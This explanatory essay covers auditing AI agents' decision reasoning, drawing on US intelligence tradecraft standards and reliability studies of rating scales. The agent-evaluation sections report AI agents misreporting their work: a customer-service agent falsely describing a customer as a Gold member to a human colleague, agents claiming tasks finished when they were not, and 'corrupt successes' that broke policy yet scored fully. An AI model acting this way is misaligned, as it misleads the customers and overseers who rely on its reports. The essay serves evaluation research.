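# Auditing the Quality of Reasoning Behind Consequential AI Decisions

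## Three things an audit can check

In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks it against a standard. Companies have long had their accounts audited, and lawyers and regulators now want audits of AI systems too, because lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use these systems in decisions that change people's lives. Most proposals would examine a whole system. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes that governments require audits of the data behind a system, the model itself and the way a company deploys it. In one of its examples, an auditor sends test applications to an insurer's pricing system, finds that customers in certain parts of town get higher rates, and traces the problem to out-of-date accident records. Such an audit can reveal that a system treats a group unfairly, but it does not settle whether the system had good grounds for its decision about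 one customer.

Good grounds for a decision have become easier to look for because AI agents can leave a record of their work. An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task or reaches a decision through a series of steps, such as reading files and calling software tools. Older credit-scoring software turned a few numbers into a score, but an agent's record can show which documents it opened, what it searched for and what arguments it wrote down. A reviewer can read this record much as a senior colleague reads a junior's file. Intelligence agencies, courts and hospitals have reviewed human reasoning this way for decades.

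### One loan, three audits

Suppose a credit union uses an AI agent to decide on car loans, and a warehouse worker applies for $12,000. The agent reads the application, a credit report, the lending policy and three months of bank statements. It works out an average income of $3,900 a month, concludes that the worker can afford the instalments, and approves the loan.

In an *outcome audit*, the auditor checks whether the decision turned out right, here by waiting to see whether the worker repays. In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the agent followed the required rules and steps and handled the required documents: whether it confirmed the applicant's identity, got consent for the credit report, consulted three months of statements and sent the notice of terms. In a *reasoning audit*, the auditor checks whether the evidence and arguments available at the time supported the decision.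 Here the bank statements show a wage of $3,000 and, in one month, a $2,700 insurance payout, so the auditor finds that the agent averaged a one-time payment into the worker's regular income.

Although the agent's reasoning was bad, the loan passes the compliance audit because the agent took every required step. If the worker is then promoted and repays in full, the loan also passes the outcome audit.

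| | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning** | The agent reads the wage correctly, the instalments fit it, and nothing changes. | The agent reads the wage correctly, but the warehouse burns down and the borrower loses the job. |
| **Bad reasoning** | The agent counts the payout as wages, and a promotion covers the mistake. | The agent counts the payout as wages, and the borrower cannot keep up. |

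Sound reasoning should produce fewer defaults over thousands of loans, but luck can outweigh it in a single case. Refusals are even harder to audit by outcome, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A reasoning audit can take place on the day of the decision, before any money is lost. Auditing early also avoids outcome bias, the tendency of reviewers who know how a case ended to judge the decision by its result.

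Researchers have found that AI systems sometimes succeed through a careless process. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 written chains of reasoning from three small language models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's cut-off for soundness. These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and the percentage would change with the cut-off, so the figure is a poor guide to a leading agent. *AgentLens* (2026) examines agents that repair software, and calls a successful repair from a poor process a "Lucky Pass". Lucky Passes made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successes, depending on the model. Some agents tried one fix after another until something worked, and others made a partial repair that passed because the tests were not thorough enough to expose it.

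An agent can also be right because it came across the answer, and ordinary scoring gives it the same credit as if it had worked the answer out. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) planted a document with the correct answer among the sources an agent could consult, then repeated the run with a wrong answer in the same document. In the simplest version, where one document was enough to answer the question, success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher when the planted answer was correct. Part of that gap may come from the wrong answers misleading the agents.

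### Task success as the usual score

Developers still compare agents mainly by outcome. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, usually whether the agent finished the task. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) draws on ten public agent benchmarks, from software repair to web browsing, and the published results for all ten record whether each agent completed each task. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), most benchmarks for agents that work through the command line score only the final state of the machine. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes current leaderboards as similarly focused on outcomes, with safety and the quality of the trail secondary or missing.

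There is a decent case for the practice, since a final state is easy to check and leaves little to argue about. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defends the success rate as the right headline number, provided that each failure is also diagnosed. But diagnosing only the failures leaves the successes unexamined, because nobody has a reason to look into them.

### Corrupt success

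Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, opened them. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow and a database to consult and change, and another language model plays the customer. Cao and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, four times on every task. They then gave GPT-5 the policy, the expected solution and the transcript of each run, and used it as an AI grader, a language model that rates reasoning or decisions against written criteria. Six criteria counted:

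- the agent's actions complied with the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- it had done what it claimed to have done, and reported what it did;
- the facts it gave the customer matched the data its tools had returned;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions.

A run was a "corrupt success" if it earned full marks on the benchmark but failed any of the six. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting.

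| Model | Shop: task done | Shop: task done, all six met | Airline: task done | Airline: task done, all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In the shop, Mistral's model scores higher than Kimi's on task success, the usual measure, but lower once the six criteria apply. A buyer who chose between them on task success would have picked the model that broke procedure more often.

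In one airline case, an agent committed a violation and still earned full marks. A customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member and asked for an exception. Full marks required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. The colleague would have had little reason to doubt the summary.

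Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the grader had flagged and upheld about 95% of them, so false alarms were rare. Their checks did not measure how many violations the grader missed, and the grader, GPT-5, was grading its own runs along with the others. In a few of the cases they upheld, the simulation was at fault. In one, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking.

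A later study, *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider gap. It ran seven models through 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and government benefits, and tied each process requirement to a cited regulation. In its opening example, two agents file the same dispute for a bank customer, but one omits a notice that the regulation requires. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, but only 116 of those also met the process requirements, so 80% of the successes failed on process. In government benefits, agents reached the right result in 84% of runs but passed both checks in only 4%. The AI grader agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 transcripts, but Yu and colleagues had used those transcripts to refine it, so its accuracy on new ones could be lower.

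Both studies are good compliance audits, but following procedure does not show good reasoning. The loan agent above took every required step but misread the income. Cao and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect an agent's flawed inference when the output happens to be correct. An agent can also break procedure while reasoning correctly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a successor to τ-bench broke at least one procedural rule. One recurring violation was doing arithmetic without the required calculator tool. In the example given, the agent broke this sensible rule but correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

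In the Gold member case, the agent had the evidence and wrote the opposite. This was a failure of reasoning, but a rule about accurate reporting also covered it. Rules cover only the reasoning errors that somebody foresaw, so a clean compliance report can mislead. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts how Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it received several adverse court rulings over its services.

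### The decision record

An auditor can work only with what somebody kept. The *decision record* is everything that an organisation keeps about one decision. For the car loan it would hold:

- **inputs:** the application, the lending policy and the agent's instructions;
- **sources read:** the credit report and bank statements, in the version the agent saw;
- **tool calls:** each request the agent sent to other software, the reply and the time;
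- **written reasoning:** the working notes the model produced on the way to its decision;
- **stated reasons:** the explanation the agent gave the applicant or the loan officer;
- **result:** the approval, its terms and any change to the lender's database.

Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, changing and communicating. These categories help an auditor, who can check what the agent read against what it had permission to see, what it changed against the policy, and what it told people against the data it had received. Yu and colleagues keep their transcripts in an append-only format, so that later entries cannot overwrite earlier ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* adds to the record the model's version, the tools it was allowed to use and the software that ran it, since the same model can perform quite differently in another setup.

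An audit cannot use the agent's own account as a substitute for the logs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, among agents built to announce completion, 75.8% of failures on one set of app-based tasks were cases in which the agent said it had finished but the system's state showed it had not. Logs can also show that a check never happened. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a tool return an ambiguous reply, so that an agent could not tell whether a booking or payment had gone through. In 235 of 310 such runs, the log contained neither a successful check of the relevant state nor a successful retry.

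Written reasoning and stated reasons need particular care, because a reason that supports a decision may have had no part in producing it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) separates *motivating* reasons, which moved the decision-maker, from *normative* reasons, which justify the decision. It describes Steve, who is refused a loan by an opaque model. A popular explanation tool fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around Steve's case and reports, say, that a higher income would have got him the loan. The tool would fit a different formula for another applicant, and neither formula describes how the model works, so Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. They also point out that an appeal judge considers only whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives. A reasoning audit can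 do the same, but it then cannot establish *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the decision. Many papers, including *GroundEval* (2026), note that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful.

### Reliability and validity

Rating an argument takes judgement, unlike checking whether a borrower repaid, so two competent people may read the same file and disagree. *Reliability* is the degree to which different reviewers give the same case the same rating. The usual measure for numerical ratings is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). If several reviewers score fifty loan decisions from 0 to 10, the scores will vary partly because some decisions are better than others and partly because reviewers differ. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between the cases. At 1 the reviewers agree perfectly, and at 0 a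 score gives no information about the case.

Researchers commonly label an ICC below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or above excellent. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of surgeons' ratings of repaired heel fractures, credits these bands to Cicchetti and colleagues. The bands are conventions, and a stricter scheme by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* adopts, labels values below 0.50 poor and only those above 0.90 excellent. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing two versions of the ICC, a consistency version that ignores constant gaps between reviewers and an absolute-agreement version that counts them. For example, if one reviewer always scores two points lower than another, the two rank the cases identically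 but never give the same score. When the consistency version is clearly higher, some reviewers are systematically harsher than others.

Averaging several reviewers helps, because their individual errors partly cancel. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The formula works because averaging *k* independent reviewers leaves the real differences between cases unchanged and divides the variation due to error by *k*. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.40, at the bottom of the "fair" band, the average of two such reviewers has a reliability of 0.80/1.40, or 0.57. Three reach 0.67, and five reach 0.77, which counts as excellent. If a single reviewer's reliability is only 0.20, it takes twelve to reach 0.75. An organisation can therefore use the formula to work out how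 many reviewers it needs. Because averaging raises reliability this much, a published ICC means little until one knows whether it describes one reviewer or the average of a panel.

The formula assumes that reviewers err independently. Five reviewers who share a misconception will agree and all be wrong, as may five copies of one AI grader. A rating's *validity* is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case good reasoning. If reviewers all reward long, confident prose, their ratings could be highly reliable and have no validity. Validity is harder to test than agreement because there is no answer key for good reasoning. One method is to plant known errors in files and see whether ratings fall. Another is to follow many decisions, so that luck averages out, and see whether those with better ratings turn out better on average.

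Three questions follow for any profession's way of judging reasoning, before anyone applies it to an AI agent:

1. **Do reviewers agree?** If they do not, the verdict on a decision depends on who happened to read it.
2. **Do their ratings track good decisions?** Agreement is worth having only if the thing reviewers agree on has some connection with deciding well.
3. **What record do they need?** A standard that relies on questioning the decision-maker afterwards, for instance, may be of little use with an agent that retains no memory of the case beyond its logs.

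## How US intelligence agencies grade analysis

Intelligence analysts often have to reach a judgment long before anyone can know whether it is right. To judge whether a foreign government is building a weapon, an analyst may have only a few intercepted messages, some satellite photographs and an informant who might be lying. The president or general who reads the report usually cannot check the evidence, so has to rely on the analyst's reasoning. US intelligence agencies have a written standard for that reasoning and a scale for grading it.

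They adopted both after two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a joint estimate in October 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Official inquiries called for better analysis, and in 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies, and required the new office to make someone responsible for the integrity of their analysis. Reports had to be timely, objective and independent of politics, draw on all available sources, and follow proper *tradecraft*, the profession's term for its methods. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces Intelligence Community Directive 203 to this mandate. ODNI first issued the directive in 2007. The version now in force, with some later amendments,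 is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

### The nine tradecraft standards

Directive 203 covers every analytic report that the agencies produce. Analysts must be objective, keep politics out of their judgments, deliver on time, use all the relevant information and follow nine tradecraft standards. Under these nine, an analyst should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods, including how old the information is and whether a source may be biased or deceptive;
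2. express and explain the uncertainty in each major judgment, and identify developments that would change it;
3. separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumed or concluded, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong;
4. identify and assess plausible alternative explanations or outcomes;
5. address what matters to the reader and what the findings imply;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message at the top, and acknowledge significant evidence on the other side;
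7. explain whether the judgment differs from earlier reports and, if so, why;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

The eighth standard requires accuracy, which the directive defines as the best judgment that the available information allows. An evaluator can therefore apply all nine standards on the day a report appears, without waiting for the outcome. Analysts must also word a judgment precisely enough for someone to check it later, and they must not avoid a difficult question for fear of being wrong. The standards cover more than reasoning, so a well-argued report can lose marks for lacking a useful map.

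### Likelihood and confidence

If one analyst uses "likely" for a 55% chance and another uses it for 90%, a reader cannot compare their reports. Directive 203 therefore gives analysts two sets of terms and ties each term to a range of probability:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
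| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use terms from only one set. If they mix the two sets, they must add a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

Another rule concerns *confidence*, which is how good a basis the analyst has for estimating an event's likelihood. A forecaster with decades of weather records can have high confidence that the chance of rain tomorrow is about even. An analyst who relies on a single informant may think a coup is likely but have low confidence in that estimate.

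Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" may conclude that the agencies have nearly ruled out a coup, although "unlikely" allows a chance of up to 45%. An analyst who follows the rule writes that a coup is unlikely and explains in a separate sentence how strong the evidence is.

### From standards to scores

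Each agency must regularly evaluate its own reports against the standards, and ODNI runs a wider evaluation programme and sends its findings to Congress. Evaluators score reports using a separate document, the *Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, because Directive 203 contains no scoring instructions. ODNI has not made the scale public, but Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied it, describes it in a blog post. It is 26 pages long, with about two pages for each standard.

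On eight of the nine standards, evaluators rate a report poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), and the document describes what a report must do to reach each level. On accuracy, the ninth standard, they choose "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". They explain their ratings in written comments and take into account the report's length, purpose and deadline. Two evaluators agree on a joint rating for each report, and a third then checks their evaluation.

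Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI adds the ratings into a total, but he expects managers to want one. A simple sum treats all the standards as equally important and lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness. A report with terrible logic can score zero for argument and still collect 21 of the 24 points on the eight numbered standards. Van Gelder instead prefers a rule, which he credits to his colleague Mark Burgman. Under one version, a report is excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good.

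### Two studies of the rating scale

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, describes the first published experiments on whether people apply the scale consistently. ODNI's research arm paid for the work. People graded reports that members of SWARM, a research project based at the University of Melbourne, had written about invented problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. There were no earlier reports to compare these with, so Marcoci and colleagues dropped the standard on changes of judgment and kept the other eight.

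In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London rated 27 reports after about half an hour with the scale. Three students rated each report, and the ICC was 0.294, which is poor. In the second, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, reading a practice report and agreeing on a rating for it. Each student then rated one new report alone. For the ten reports with three ratings, the ICC was 0.612, which counts as good. The average gap between two raters fell from 5.4 points to 4.1 on a 24-point scale. These ICCs measure the reliability of the three raters' combined ratings. For a single rater, Marcoci and colleagues found that reliability was low and that training had a negligible effect.

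They also looked for evidence of validity by comparing the students' ratings with marks out of 100 that SWARM members had already given the same reports. These members knew the problems well and had not used the scale. The correlation between the marks and the ratings was 0.293 without training and 0.614 with it, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked the reports identically. The students were picking up some of what these more experienced readers saw. But the experts came from the project that had produced the reports, and the results don't show that professional intelligence evaluators would agree with them.

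The benefit of training is uncertain for several reasons. With only ten reports, the 95% interval for the trained raters runs from −0.101 to 0.894, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement to near-perfect agreement. It also overlaps heavily with the interval for the untrained raters. Marcoci and colleagues had chosen the reports on which the first group of students disagreed most, so agreement would probably have been higher the second time even without training. Students who had trained together also rated the same report. If one group had settled on a lenient reading of the scale, its members would all have given their report high marks, and their shared leniency would have raised the ICC as if it were a real difference in quality between reports.

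SWARM then ran a larger study that avoided this problem by having every rater score every report. Fifteen humanities postgraduates with experience marking essays trained together for two hours, then each rated all 64 reports alone over four days. The table gives the results of both studies.

| Raters | Reports | ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: three, untrained | 27 | 0.294 | −0.330 to 0.654 |
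| First study: three, briefly trained | 10 | 0.612 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
| Second study: one | 64 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| Second study: average of two | 64 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| Second study: average of three | 64 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
| Second study: average of fifteen | 64 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to the single-rater figure, predicts a reliability of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the observed values. The intervals are narrower than in the first study, but the three-rater interval still runs from barely fair to excellent. A single evaluator's score is a poor basis for praising or rejecting a report.

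Some criteria were much weaker than others. Raters disagreed so much about visual material that dropping this criterion raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Accuracy scores had little connection with scores on the other criteria. In the first study, training brought raters closer together on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but not on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments or the quality of the argument, which are the three criteria that matter most to an auditor of reasoning.

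The fifteen raters also discussed the scale in a focus group. Some felt that it rewarded a report for having separate headings for evidence and assumptions, even when the report separated them badly. One complained that a report had scored very well because its main message was clear, even though it didn't answer the question. Another pointed out that an analyst who gave a probability with no explanation could get "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. These complaints are about the scale's validity, which a high ICC cannot guarantee.

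Both studies departed from the official procedure by averaging independent scores, whereas ODNI's evaluators discuss a report and agree on a joint rating. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it also lets a forceful evaluator win the other over, in which case the second opinion adds little. Van Gelder concludes that outsiders do not know how reliable the scale is when the agencies use it on real reports, though the Melbourne results make him cautiously optimistic.

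### Critics and replies

Some critics deny that poor analysis was the main cause of the failures that led to the directive. As Marcoci and colleagues recount, the intelligence scholar John Gentry mostly blames political leaders and the way governments organise and use intelligence. The case of "Curve Ball", the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, partly supports this view. The only US intelligence official to have met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had or had not said. If leaders had already decided on war, a clearer description of the source would have made little difference.

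Gentry also argues that analysts followed most of these principles long before 2004, and that the standards are too broad for them to learn anything new. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, calls most of the standards "fairly commonsensical". He believes good analysis comes from knowledge and insight, which no agency can produce by tightening its procedures.

Marcoci and colleagues reply that even Gentry accepts that analysts have a lot of room for error, so a standard could bring modest improvements even if it didn't prevent the next great surprise. They also think their first experiment counts against the charge that the standards are mere common sense, since untrained readers applied them so differently. That answers only part of the objection, because two people can agree that an argument should be logical and still disagree about whether a particular argument is.

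Supporters of the directive have pointed to rising scores. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the drafting of the standards at ODNI, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed analysis getting better. Such scores could rise because analysts reason better, or because they have learned what evaluators reward. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers raise a related worry that the agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" on the idea that analysts who follow the process will be right more often. Neither experiment tested that idea.

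Van Gelder thinks evaluators need standards but finds the divisions between these ones poorly drawn. The first standard covers sources, data and methods together, so an evaluator has to give a single rating for all three, even if a report describes its sources well and its methods not at all. Other standards overlap. Evaluators score alternatives and argument separately, but much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation for some evidence, which an analyst cannot do well without considering rival explanations.

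He also objects to the amount of work grading takes. To decide whether a report has covered the plausible alternatives, an evaluator has to think of them independently, and doing this for every standard can take as much effort as writing the report. He suggests that experts start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults. This would be quicker when an organisation only needs to know whether a report is good enough to use, but it would give the author less guidance on how to improve.

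### The CIA's review of the 2016 Russia assessment

The CIA later audited, in unusual detail, the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The agencies had concluded that President Vladimir Putin ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton, and help Donald Trump win. In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told its analysis directorate to examine how the agencies had reached these conclusions. The resulting memo, *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), concentrates on the judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump. The reviewers compared the assessment with Directive 203 but gave no scores.

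Many of their findings concern procedure. President Obama ordered the assessment on 6 December 2016, and the main authors had less than a week to write it and less than two days to agree on the text with other agencies. Most of the people who had to approve the assessment did not see the secret report behind its third judgment until a meeting on 19 December, or just before it. One working day before that meeting, CIA Director John Brennan told his staff that the agency heads already agreed about Russia's intentions. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau had no part in the work.

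The reviewers also faulted the reasoning itself, because the evidence did not support the level of confidence in one judgment. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin aspired to help Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence. High confidence generally meant good information from several sources, according to an annex to the assessment, but this judgment was based mainly on one secret CIA report. The reviewers therefore sided with the NSA. They compared the confidence level with the agencies' own definition and the evidence behind the judgment, which they could do without knowing what Putin really wanted.

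An early draft hid the problem because it combined all three aims in one finding, and several good sources supported the first two. When the NSA and others objected, the authors made the third aim a separate judgment, which made its weaker support visible. An evaluator who rates a report as a whole could easily miss this kind of fault.

The assessment also neglected alternatives. It left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. In one case it cited the part of a report that supported the first two aims and omitted a part that conflicted with the third. Most analysts had reasoned that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton amounted to helping Trump. The reviewers found this plausible but noted that it was an inference that few sources confirmed.

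They were harshest about the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The authors and several senior CIA managers had opposed using it, but the agency heads attached a two-page summary. According to a disclaimer, the agencies had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions, but the main text listed the summary among the support for the third judgment.

Even so, the reviewers judged the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its tradecraft robust. The authors had cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 public sources and had been open about gaps in the evidence. The reviewers also checked a disputed clause in the key secret report against the raw intelligence. One CIA officer had remarked that "five people read it five ways", but the reviewers found that the authors' reading fitted the raw intelligence best. They could check this only because the agency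 had kept the underlying material as well as the finished report.

### The dispute over motives

The reviewers question the motives of the Obama White House. They argue that the election was over, so there was no clear operational need to finish the assessment before the change of president. In the press release announcing the review, the CIA (2025) quotes Ratcliffe's accusation that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment". The release lists the procedural failures but omits the finding that the assessment was defensible. It also omits the drafters' consistent statements that they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions.

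Ratcliffe's motives are also open to question. Trump had appointed him, and the judgment he singled out concerned Russian help for Trump. The directorate criticised the 2016 authors for haste and for leaving agencies out, but it finished its own work in under two months and did not coordinate its memo with the other agencies. Critics also see wider political pressure on analysts. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and cancelled security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics think Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001.

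These suspicions do not refute the finding about confidence, because anyone with access to the assessment and its sources can repeat the comparison, whatever the reviewers hoped to find. Motives matter more in the choice of what to audit. An official who audits only reports with unwelcome conclusions can find real faults in every one and still give a false picture of the agency's work.

A later case raises that concern more sharply. The CIA (2026) announced in February that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised for failing tradecraft standards and lacking political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal CIA review agreed. Ratcliffe released three of them, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa,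 and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. The CIA did not explain in the announcement which tradecraft standard each report failed, so readers cannot check these verdicts as they can the one about confidence in 2016. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, describes a survey in which CIA analysts expressed concern about political influence on their work.

An organisation that audits AI decisions would also be tempted to choose convenient cases. It could guard against this by selecting cases at random and publishing its findings on each standard.

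### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The nine standards have not changed since 2015, and ODNI has made only technical amendments to the directive. One strengthened the independence of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or poor tradecraft. The most recent requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year.

In December 2025, Congress (2025) passed a law with sections on an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity and on annual training in the standards. The Senate's version required the training to include instruction on avoiding political bias, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The U.S. Code also requires ODNI to report to Congress each year on the number and themes of complaints to the ombuds about the standards.

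A bill now before Congress would write the nine standards into law. ODNI could then add to them but not contradict them. Most reports of 300 words or more would need a separate section explaining their tradecraft, with an exception for the President's Daily Brief. The section would have to cover sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments, but not the quality of the argument.

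The bill would also make agencies measure how well they follow the standards and use the results to evaluate individual performance. That would be risky if the scores came from single evaluators, given the ICC of 0.366 in the Melbourne study. A compulsory tradecraft section could encourage the box-ticking that the Melbourne raters complained about, though it would help evaluators find an analyst's assumptions.

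### Holding AI-written analysis to the directive

Directive 203 covers any analytic report an agency issues, with no exception for text drafted by an AI system. But several of its requirements are written for a human author. For example, analysts must be aware of their own assumptions and explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. If a language model drafts the report, the agency has to decide whether the stated confidence belongs to the model or to the officer who approved the text.

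The Belfer Center report considers whether AI systems can meet the tradecraft standards, including those for separating information from assumptions and analyzing alternatives. It calls for ODNI to update the directive, and argues that users need to be able to understand and question an AI system's output before they can have confidence in it.

Existing standards require analysts to describe their sources and methods. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, proposes that they also describe the data that went into an AI system, the prompts that people gave it and the reasons for choosing a particular model. A reviewer could then see whether an analyst had asked a leading question or had tried several models and kept the most agreeable answer. The article also recommends using AI to test a conclusion against many competing hypotheses, which takes human analysts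 a long time. It recommends that agencies build the standards into the AI tools themselves, but warns that tradecraft can turn into a bureaucratic performance.

ODNI already has a separate AI directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which closes part of the gap, according to the Cipher Brief article. ODNI has also standardised how analysts cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. The pending Senate bill would add a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or altered. It would also require ODNI to issue guidance on AI agents, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

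The two reliability studies used reports written by people, so their ICCs may not apply to AI-written reports. Box-ticking could be a greater danger with AI, because a language model can easily produce the headings, caveats and lists of alternatives that earn points on the scale. Evaluators who read only the finished report would struggle to tell whether the model had actually compared hypotheses or had only written a paragraph in the right format.

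Reviewers would do better with the full decision record. The CIA's reviewers caught the selective quotation in the 2016 assessment by comparing the text with the intelligence behind it. If an agency keeps the full decision record for an AI agent, a reviewer can make the same comparison and look for contrary evidence that the agent retrieved but left out of its report.

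## Whether better-judged reasoning gives better forecasts

Researchers have no answer key for the quality of reasoning, so they test ratings of it on arguments whose conclusions they can check. If the ratings measure good reasoning, higher-rated arguments should support accurate answers more often.

Few professional decisions allow a test of whether better-judged reasoning gives better results. A patient who recovers, for example, might have recovered under another treatment. Puzzles with known answers do allow such a test, and they involve little luck because most contain everything a solver needs. Forecasts do too, because everyone can eventually see whether the event happened. They resemble real decisions more closely than puzzles do, but luck affects the result.

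The intelligence agencies' standard assumes that good tradecraft makes judgments more accurate. That assumption is still untested, and the nearest evidence is not encouraging. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, which had a reputation for high quality, with a prediction market in which people across the agencies bet points on the same events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than the reports' forecasts. But the comparison did not include poorly reasoned reports, so good tradecraft may still have helped.

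### Choosing between two arguments

The SWARM project in Melbourne, whose members wrote the reports in the rating-scale experiments, also collected arguments about puzzles. Eighteen teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to work on problems that included syllogisms, visual patterns, and photographs to locate. They wrote 279 arguments, averaging 162 words. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) then showed raters two arguments about the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. The novice raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The experts had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and had taught and graded logic courses.

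| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 218 | 6 |
| Problems judged | 17 | 9 |
| Chose the argument behind the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Agreement between raters on the same pair | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

Guessing would give 50% in both percentage rows. The experts judged only nine problems, so the choice of problems could explain part of their lead. In a separate analysis of the problems that both groups judged, novices chose the argument behind the more accurate answer 66% of the time and experts 76%.

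Comparing two arguments can be easier than scoring one. To rate an argument "good" on a four-point scale, a rater has to decide what "good" requires and apply the same threshold to every later argument. A harsh rater will set that threshold higher than a lenient one, but both can still pick the same argument in a direct comparison. Raters chose quickly partly because they had usually read both arguments in earlier pairs.

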